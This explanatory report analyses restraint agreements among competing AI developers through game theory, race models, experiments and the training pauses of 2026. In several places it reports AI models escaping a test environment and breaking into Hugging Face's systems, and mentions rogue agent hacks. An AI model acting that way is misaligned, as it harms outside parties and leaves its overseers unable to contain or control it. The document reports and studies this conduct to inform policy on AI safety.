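# Restraint agreements among competing AI developers: how mixed motives affect whether they last

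## What is a restraint agreement, and what are mixed motives?

A restraint agreement is a formal or informal understanding between rival developers of artificial intelligence (AI) that each will hold back if the others do. Rivals have long made such agreements about weapons and prices. The issue became practical for AI companies in July 2026, when more than a thousand of their employees signed a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may need a way to buy time, yet each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. A developer can sincerely prefer a slower race and still judge that slowing down alone would only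 let a less careful rival take its place.

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up, without stopping it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. They were therefore requesting the means to make a restraint agreement, and the statement commits nobody to one. Some signers had doubts about pacing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked one.

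The list grew from 1,171 names to the 1,386 given in the references of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). It included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the statement as companies, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

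A slowdown would affect these companies differently. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, depend largely on selling access to their models and on investors' money. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta can also draw on large advertising businesses. SpaceX, the rocket company, owns the laboratory xAI. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that Chinese developers are closing the gap by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios also puts the share of the stock market that depends on hopes for AI at roughly 40 percent, so the pressure to keep going also comes from outside the laboratories.

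### What developers can hold back, and how firmly

Restraint means giving up or delaying a step in AI development or use that a developer could take and would profit from. A developer can hold off training a new model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company paused its own training in July 2026, after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer can also finish a model but limit its internal use, especially in building the next model. This kind of restraint is the most relevant to the worry in the July statement, because automated research would happen inside a company before any customer saw the result. A developer can also delay a model's release or offer the model only to selected customers. Even when it sells a model widely, it can block particular uses, for instance by training the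 model to refuse to help with cyberattacks.

The condition about profit excludes gestures that give up nothing. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so OpenAI gave up nothing by keeping it from the public. It did give up something when it deactivated the model and cut off its own researchers. A delay that officials impose is little evidence of a company's own willingness to hold back, even though customers wait just as long. Nolan described one such case, in which OpenAI had to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after the government found worrying capabilities in it.

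Developers can commit themselves to restraint more or less firmly. The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form | What it consists of | What a breach costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pledge | A rule that one developer sets for itself and can rewrite | Embarrassment |
| Parallel pledges | Similar rules that several developers announce separately | Embarrassment, and an unflattering comparison with rivals |
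| Conditional pledge | A promise to hold back for as long as named rivals do | The rivals' restraint |
| Joint agreement | Common terms that all parties accept | The rivals' restraint, and damages if a court will enforce the terms |
| Accord with a government | Terms that developers also promise to public officials | Official goodwill, and perhaps harsher rules |
| Statute | A legal duty, whether or not the developer agrees | Fines or court orders |

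The ranking measures how hard a commitment is to escape, not how much a developer gives up, so a strict pledge can demand more than a vague law. OpenAI's safety policy contains a demanding unilateral pledge to pause development if a model reaches the risk level it calls "critical", until the company can build better controls. According to Nolan, several outside experts believed that the Hugging Face breach may have met that threshold. OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July. The pledge's weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether it applies.

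Firmer forms of restraint followed within weeks. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Several American states have gone further and passed laws. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three of these laws called the recent misbehaviour of AI agents a warning shot.

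A company may want the stronger forms because they make its promises believable. Schelling (1980) used corporate law to explain this in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a founding work of game theory first published in 1960. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because a firm that nobody can sue cannot make a promise that others will rely on, and so cannot borrow or sign contracts. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down has a similar reason to accept a penalty for defecting, that is, breaking the agreement while the others keep it.

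### Securing an agreement and keeping it

Rivals who want restraint have to agree on terms and then keep to them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treated these as two linked problems in agreements between states. In the bargaining phase, many deals are possible, and every party prefers some deal to none. But the parties rank the deals differently, and each can bluff about the least it would accept or hold out for better terms. In the enforcement phase, the terms are fixed, and each party has short-run reasons to cheat on them.

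Two AI developers could fail at the first stage, and sign no agreement, even if both want a slower race. A company in the lead would happily freeze capabilities at their current level, but a company six months behind would rather catch up first.

Fearon also shows that expecting a long relationship can make an agreement easier to enforce but harder to negotiate. When parties expect to deal with one another for a long time, the threat of future retaliation discourages cheating. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because a party that accepts poor terms will be stuck with them. On this reasoning, a six-month pause should be easier to negotiate than a permanent agreement, but harder to enforce.

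Schelling pointed out that parties to a bargain often cannot observe compliance, so they may have to base the bargain on something they can observe, even if it is not what they care about. An employer who cannot see theft may have to treat a given loss of inventory as proof of it. Similarly, people outside an AI company cannot see whether it develops its models "carefully", but they can see when it releases them. Schelling also recommended dividing a large bargain into small ones. If two parties each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays too, each may fear that the other will cheat. If they pay in small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment, and each payment gives the other party a reason to make the next.

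This works only where the step can be divided into parts. Shorter delays and partial limits on internal use are easier to exchange this way than a single training run that might produce a decisive lead, which can't easily be split.

### Mixed motives between rivals and inside them

Schelling also supplied the term "mixed-motive game" for a situation in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Their interests conflict completely in chess and agree completely when a telephone call drops and two people must work out who should ring back. Wars, strikes and negotiations lie in between. Schelling remarked that English has no good word for people who are partners and opponents at once. He added that "mixed" described the relation between the players, not one person's uncertainty about what he wants.

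AI developers also have the other kind of mixture. The same company wants commercial success and is anxious to avoid disaster, and *mixed motives* here means that combination within one actor. Sometimes a single employee shows it. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote when he signed the July statement that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a collection by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), includes the remark.

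Motives also differ among people within a company. In an early tally that thezvi reproduced, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. The figures are poor measures of how many people worry, because the tally was from the first day and the headcounts came from LinkedIn, but they do suggest that the balance of motives differs between companies.

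Each developer's own mixed motives help to create the mixed-motive game between them. Two companies that care only about revenue and their lead have nothing to agree on if both earn more in a fast race than in a slow one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from this situation, which game theorists call Deadlock. In every round, a player earns more from unsafe development than from safe development whatever the other does, and two players who are always unsafe finish richer than two who are always safe. The researchers then added a risk of ruin that builds up through unsafe choices. Once that risk exceeds about 13 percent for a player who never chooses safety, two safe players do better over the whole race than two unsafe ones, although the unsafe choice remains tempting in each round.

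Fear of disaster gives competitors a common interest that their commercial motives alone would not. They still have those commercial motives, so each would like the other to do more of the holding back. In the experiment, the risk falls on the player who takes it, but a serious AI accident could harm everyone, including a developer that had been careful. This gives each company a stronger interest in its rivals' restraint, but a company that holds back alone removes only part of the risk it faces.

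### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Whether such a common interest can support an agreement depends on what each developer would do if the other held back. Two standard games differ on this point, and three terms help compare them. A *best reply* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others choose. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which each is a best reply to the rest, so no player gains by changing course alone. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff received one period from now. It matters when players meet repeatedly.

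In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint racing. The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers in separate cells, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces to the mathematician Albert Tucker. A prosecutor offers each robber a better deal for confessing, whether or not the other confesses, so both confess and fare worse than if both had kept silent. For the same reason, joint racing is the only equilibrium between the developers. Trust does not help, because a developer that fully believes its rival's promise to hold back still gains by racing. The promise needs enforcement, meaning a penalty or reward that changes the payoff from racing.

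In the assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. The game has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, and the players can get stuck in joint racing even though both would be better off with joint restraint. The economist Amartya Sen introduced it in 1967 as the "assurance problem" (Hammond 2008, *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*).

Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, explains the difficulty with a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only together, but each can catch a hare alone. The deer is worth more, but anyone who waits for it while the others chase hares gets nothing. In Skyrms's example, a hunter should wait for the deer only if he is more than 75 percent sure that his companion will too. The hunters don't need to punish deserters, because nobody who expects the others to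 stay wants to desert, but they do need "a measure of trust".

Trust is harder to establish as the group grows. In the version Hammond describes, cooperation is a player's best reply only if all the others cooperate, so one company that doubts the others could undo the restraint of the rest. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), Schelling expected rational players who knew each other's preferences to settle on the peaceful outcome, but he thought that a little nervousness about the other side's intentions could spread and destroy it.

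Commentators disagree about which game AI developers are playing. Axios called their position a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone might be safer if all slowed down together, while anyone who slowed alone would risk defeat. That description fits the assurance game equally well, since holding back alone is the worst outcome there too. The pressure "not to unilaterally slow" in the July statement also fits both games. The two games differ in whether a developer would still race if it were sure that its rivals were holding back.

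Two papers on races between states argue that a race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that racing to artificial general intelligence is always the better choice, which it identifies as central to the case for racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) holds that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. Both arguments depend on how likely the players think disaster is, so a company that thinks the danger is small could still be in a prisoner's dilemma while its more worried rival is in an assurance game.

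What the July statement could achieve depends on whether developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the lab Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. In an assurance game, this knowledge is useful in itself because developers who know that their rivals are also worried have more reason to expect restraint from them, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would race even with that knowledge.

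## Does a developer that fears disaster still race?

A developer that fears disaster may still do better by racing, depending on how heavily it weighs disaster against commercial success and how much its own racing adds to the danger its rival already creates.

### How much fear changes the incentive

The numbers in the following example are invented. Two developers each decide once whether to hold back or race. Each earns 10 if both hold back and 6 if both race. A developer that races alone earns 14, and one that holds back alone earns 2. The probability of a disaster is 0 if both hold back, 0.16 if one races and 0.20 if both race. A disaster harms both developers, whoever causes it, so each subtracts from its earnings the probability of disaster multiplied by L, the loss it assigns to a disaster.

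If the rival holds back, a developer gets 10 by holding back and 14 − 0.16L by racing, so racing is better when L is below 25. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 − 0.16L by holding back and 6 − 0.20L by racing. Racing still gains the developer 4, but it now raises the probability of disaster by only 0.04, so it is better when L is below 100.

When L is below 25, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When L is between 25 and 100, each does best by copying the other, as in an assurance game. When L is above 100, each does better by holding back, even if the other races. The table shows the case of L = 50.

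| Developer | Rival | Earnings | Probability of disaster | Expected loss | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Races | Holds back | 14 | 0.16 | 8 | 6 |
| Holds back | Races | 2 | 0.16 | 8 | −6 |
| Races | Races | 6 | 0.20 | 10 | −4 |

Against a restrained rival, this developer gets 10 by holding back and only 6 by racing. Against a racing rival, it gets −4 by racing and −6 by holding back. It should therefore hold back if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that the rival will too. At L = 30 that chance would have to be at least 78 percent, and at L = 80 only 8 percent. So the more a developer fears disaster, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will hold back, even where the added fear does not change the type of game.

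The middle region exists because the first developer to race adds most of the risk. Racing earns a developer an extra 4 whatever its rival does, but the first to race adds 16 percentage points of risk and the second adds 4. Once one developer is racing, the other would lose those extra earnings by holding back and would remove only a fifth of the added risk.

This pattern is plausible if either developer alone could build the dangerous system, because a second racer would then mostly duplicate the threat. But if each racer independently had a 16 percent chance of causing a disaster, two racers would create a risk of about 29 percent. The upper threshold would fall from 100 to about 30, and the assurance game would almost disappear. If a close contest made both developers much more careless, the second racer could add more risk than the first. Over some range of L, each developer would then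 want to race only if the other held back, a game known as Chicken.

L is the loss that a developer counts, which may be far smaller than the loss to the world. In this example, a company that counted only its own lost earnings could not reach an L of 25, because the most it can earn is 14. It would have to care about harm to others or have many more years of profit at stake. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds a similar sequence when two firms respond to each other over time, even if they care only about profit: low disaster risk leads to racing, intermediate risk allows either racing or pacing, and high risk leaves only pacing.

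Doubting the danger has the same effect as a smaller L. A developer that thinks every disaster probability is half as large needs an L of 50, not 25, before it will match a rival's restraint. One unworried developer is enough to start a race, because a developer with an L of 10 races whatever its rival does, and a rival with an L of 50 then does better by racing too. A developer's choice therefore depends on what it believes about its rival's motives as well as on its own.

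### The first race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and lets them choose any degree of caution instead of one of only two. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

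A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by cutting corners.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance but makes its win more dangerous. The two effects balance when safety s equals μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if μ is at least en. Adding teams or increasing enmity therefore lowers safety. The next table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ = 2.

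| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The effect of information on risk surprised the researchers. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader needs to be only careless enough to stay ahead of the second team, so it can be careful with a large lead but cuts corners when a rival is close. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. Full information can still be safer than private information if enmity is low and skill brings little reward. And if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely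 to win.

This result does not necessarily count against restraint agreements, which usually require rivals to learn about one another. The teams in the model have no agreement to monitor, so they use the information only to decide how much caution to drop. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can get in the way of building trust and reaching agreements.

A larger limitation is that the model limits how much a team can fear disaster. In a disaster, a team loses at most the value of its own success, and this outcome is never worse for it than a hated rival's victory. In the constructed example, L can never exceed the prize. The model therefore covers ambitious teams with moderate fears, but not a developer that thinks a disaster would be ten times worse than losing.

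### What makes restraint easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this reasoning to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that a company that spends less on safety improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut back too. The companies may all end up in roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous systems.

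They named five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust between the developers. The other four correspond to the payoffs in the constructed example: a large shared gain from joint restraint, a small loss for a developer that holds back alone, a small gain for one that races alone, and a large shared loss from joint racing.

If a lone racer earned 12 instead of 14, the lower threshold would fall from 25 to 12.5, so companies with half as much fear would return a rival's restraint. If a company holding back alone earned 4 instead of 2, the lower threshold wouldn't change, but the upper one would fall from 100 to 50, so more companies would hold back without waiting for their rivals. A government that wants companies to keep an agreement should therefore reduce what a defector gains. If it wants a company to go first, it should limit how much that company could lose.

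Askell and colleagues mostly treated companies as if they cared only about profit. They thought this unrealistic but used it as a worst case, because they expected a company's other motives to nearly always favour caution. They also warned that treating companies this way can lead them to behave this way.

Their analysis also suggests that regulation, lawsuits and customers can raise L for a company that cares only about money. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early too, but these pressures make them bear much of the cost of unsafe products. The pressures work less well for AI, partly because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is. Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

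The argument holds only if being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that it may not be, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If being first brings little advantage, developers have less reason to race.

### Uncertainty about rivals

Later models cover how close the race is and what the competitors know. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states that are introducing a dangerous military technology and must trade safety against speed. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. They also qualified the earlier warning about information, finding that disclosure reduces competition if it shows states that they are far apart but gives them more reason to cut corners on safety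 if it shows that they are close.

Hostility also affects whether a competitor that is behind takes risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states use a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. It finds that a lagging state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable.

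Economists still study races in which everyone decides once, as in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, this paper, like *Racing to the Precipice*, analyses how the incentive to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. A one-time decision fits a final race to build a single system better than it fits companies that release new models every few months and can react to one another.

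### When disaster is worse than losing

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* removes the limit on how much a competitor can fear disaster. It concerns states and borrows two premises from those who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the state that builds it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, well informed, and care above all about survival.

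The paper calls the race a trust dilemma because of three dangers that it derives from these premises. A state that expects to lose the race might attack before the leader finishes. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. The few people who controlled the system could escape democratic checks at home.

The paper illustrates this with an example in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that the other will too. This fits the paper's conclusion that verification does not need to be close to perfect.

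Calling the race a trust problem leaves open how much trust restraint requires. Another example in the same paper implies a much stricter standard. A state about to build superintelligence sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it and a 20 percent chance that its rival will build it if the state does not. It fears both outcomes equally. The paper concludes that this state will go ahead. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that its rival would too.

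The argument applies only partly to companies. Losing control would endanger a company's staff and owners along with everyone else. But a company does not usually expect a competitor to bomb its data centres, and it can profit from a lead that gives nobody a military advantage. So it can have a strong reason to race even if it lacks some of the fears that the paper attributes to states.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how much a state must fear disaster before it stops racing. Their model also has two states. It sets the value of winning safely at 1 and lets the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, C, be any multiple of that. Racing makes a state faster than pausing does, but brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if that state wins. Pausing is completely safe. The term "pause" is slightly misleading because a pausing state can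 still win, so the choice resembles one between careful and careless development.

Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner gains everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. Under the model's formulas, pausing is then the best reply to a pause once C exceeds about 1.6, and the best reply to racing once C exceeds about 8.9. Between those values the states are in an assurance game, for the same reason as in the constructed example: one racing state creates a 12 percent risk of catastrophe, and a second raises it only to 15 percent. With twice as much uncertainty, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed is less likely to decide the race.

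Unequal rivals can respond differently to the same fear. Suppose one state has an 88 percent chance of winning whenever both make the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, this leader pauses even if the other state races, while the other state races even if the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". Trust would not solve it, because the trailing state would race even if it fully believed the leader's promise to pause.

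Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as high, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes. This evidence suggests that concern has grown, but it can't show whether C is closer to 1 or to 9.

### How people and language models played the race

In these models, players calculate their best replies. Two studies from 2026 tested how real people play. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people completed an online game as companies in a technology race. Each person faced one anonymous competitor and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

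If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 unit per round, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Unsafe choices put only the winner or tied winners at risk of losing everything they had earned in the race. For someone who always chose unsafe development, that risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

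The size of the risk mattered less than expected. Participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent risk group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. In a comparison planned in advance, the researchers found practically no difference between the two higher levels. The gap between the lowest level and the other two was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured separately, did not predict how they played.

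The opponent's behaviour mattered more. The odds of a participant choosing unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Participants who had fallen behind also chose unsafe development more often. After a round in which both had played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third.

The paper takes its title from this second finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the first. It came from an unplanned, exploratory analysis. The result was barely statistically significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The estimated relationship reversed after participants had made an unsafe choice themselves. The finding therefore only weakly supports the concern about developers that fall behind.

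In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano did so 54 percent of the time, close to the human average of 56 percent. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

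The players reacted differently in ways the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, much like a player following a threshold. People varied far more. When the researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, they found humans in all of them, while most of the models kept to a few.

The researchers also compared the players with a simulation in which successful strategies spread through a population. Its main version predicted unsafe play 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle risk and 2 percent at the highest. Unsafe play among the human participants showed no such collapse. A clear threshold in a payoff table can therefore be a poor guide to where real players change their behaviour.

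Changing the instructions' description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the models' unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In races with three to five players, the two OpenAI models tested did not become steadily less safe as competitors were added. This is only weak evidence against the earlier model's prediction that extra teams increase the danger, because the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

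It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not among the seven in the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time, so a model can give a sensible-looking answer without knowing what its move would do.

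Strangers playing a laboratory game for a few pounds tended to respond to unsafe choices with unsafe choices, so this reaction can occur without pressure from shareholders or a board. The game cannot show how often companies would do the same, because their leaders decide over months, with advisers and with their reputations at stake, and can talk to their rivals. The experiment also did not measure how much competition itself increases risk-taking, because every participant had a competitor.

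Each participant bore only the risk of their own choices, so they had no shared disaster to fear. They also could not promise each other anything, so the experiment did not test whether an agreement would have changed their choices.

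## Can rivals tell caution from self-interest?

In the constructed example, a developer that sets the loss from a disaster at L = 50 should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. It has to estimate that chance from the rival's behaviour, but much of what an AI company does to make its models safer is also good for business. Scholars of international relations have studied a similar problem since the early Cold War, when each superpower had to guess whether the other was arming out of fear or ambition.

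### The security dilemma

John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no authority above them fear attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. Their neighbours cannot be sure the power is only for protection, so they feel less safe and arm too. This can happen even if no group wants to conquer another.

Robert Jervis proposed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. If attacking is easier than defending, even a state that only wants to keep what it has may feel it must strike first. The other is whether states can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only defensive weapons. The dilemma is most dangerous when offence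 has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look the same.

A large lead among AI developers resembles an offensive advantage. If AI systems take over much of AI research, a company that is slightly ahead could pull further ahead every month, and one that waited might never catch up. If followers can instead copy the leader's work cheaply, a company loses less by waiting and the dilemma is milder.

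The second variable looks worse for developers, because safety research often improves the product too. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in September that Meta was rapidly increasing the share of its work that goes into alignment (making models behave as intended). The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports his reason, which was that people need agents they can trust "to reliably do what they ask". A rival that sees Meta hire alignment researchers can't tell whether Meta is being careful or building a better product. Delaying a large training run is a clearer sign of caution, because the delay itself doesn't make a model more capable.

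The analogy with states fails in several ways. One is that Herz's dilemma arises because states have no authority above them, whereas companies answer to courts. The European Union's strict liability rules, for example, start on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability gives even a company that cares only about money a reason to be careful, so rivals have more trouble telling why a company is being cautious.

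Customers and investors can also push a company to slow down or speed up. Customers dislike models that behave unpredictably, but they also leave for more capable ones. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. A state that disarms does not usually risk losing its citizens to a neighbour within weeks.

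### What a costly signal can reveal

Charles Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) distinguishes security-seeking states from greedy ones. A security-seeking state wants to keep what it has and competes only if it feels unsafe, while a greedy state wants more even when it is safe. Reassurance can calm a security-seeking state, but a greedy state may treat it as an opportunity.

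Every company wants to grow, so none fits the security-seeking type exactly. A more useful distinction is between a cautious company, which will match a rival's restraint, and a purely commercial one, which will race even if the rival holds back. In the constructed example, a developer with L = 50 is cautious and one with L = 10 is commercial. A cautious company also races if it doubts its rival will hold back, so rivals can't tell a company's type from racing alone.

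Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explains how states can overcome this problem with costly signals. A costly signal reveals an actor's motive because an actor without that motive would lose too much by imitating it. The signal must be large enough to deter an insincere actor but small enough that a sincere one can risk it. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War, when Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions, including unilateral troop cuts, that an expansionist leader would have been unlikely to make.

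Suppose a developer with L = 50 thinks there is a 0.25 chance that its rival is cautious. It expects a cautious rival to hold back and a commercial one to race. Its expected payoff is −2 from holding back and −1.5 from racing, so it slightly prefers to race.

The rival then pauses. If cautious companies pause with probability 0.8 and commercial ones with probability 0.2, Bayes' rule gives the new chance that the rival is cautious:

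(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.57

This is above one third, so the developer should now hold back. But if commercial companies pause with probability 0.7, the same calculation gives 0.28, which is below one third, so the developer should still race. The table also shows what happens to trust if the rival does not pause.

| Chance that a commercial company pauses | Trust after a pause | Trust if there is no pause |
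|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

From this starting point, a single pause changes the developer's decision only if a cautious company is at least one and a half times as likely to make it as a commercial one. Weaker signals can add up, but it would take four independent pauses of the weakest kind in the table to change the decision. If the same business reason explains all four, they are little better as evidence than one.

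The effect also depends on how much the observer fears disaster. A developer with L = 80 would hold back even without the pause, while one with L = 30 would still race after the most informative pause in the table.

The example also shows how much a developer must give up by pausing before a commercial company would refuse to imitate it. Suppose the pause is certain to persuade the rival to hold back. A commercial developer with L = 10 could then race alone and get 12.4, instead of the 4 it gets when both race, so it would give up as much as 8.4 to deceive the rival. A cautious developer with L = 50 would move from −4 when both race to 10 when both hold back, so it would give up as much as 14. Only the cautious developer would therefore accept a pause that meant giving up between 8.4 and 14. That is a large sacrifice, since each company gets only 10 when both hold back. A smaller one can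 still be informative if some commercial companies don't think of pausing to deceive a rival, or doubt that it would work.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

The first big test came on 18 August, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its coming model Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls "critical".

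OpenAI described the pause as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold after the two weeks, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Altman still expected to release new models soon, and that the pause would affect later ones.

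A purely commercial company might well have paused too. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, and a second breach could have brought lawsuits and lost it customers. *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (ARY News, 2026) reports that the company's own rules also required stronger safeguards before work on Astra could resume. Following its own rules when they were inconvenient is some evidence of good faith, but a pause that no rule required would be stronger evidence.

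Liu quotes online commenters who suspected that companies could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders can hardly tell the difference. But OpenAI's investors were already disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. A company under that pressure loses more by slowing down, so its pause is a stronger signal if the safety explanation is true.

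A rival cannot respond to restraint it has not heard about. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in July. Nolan described Anthropic as the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause. Because the disclosure came late, Anthropic's pause could do little to reassure OpenAI while OpenAI was deciding on its own pause.

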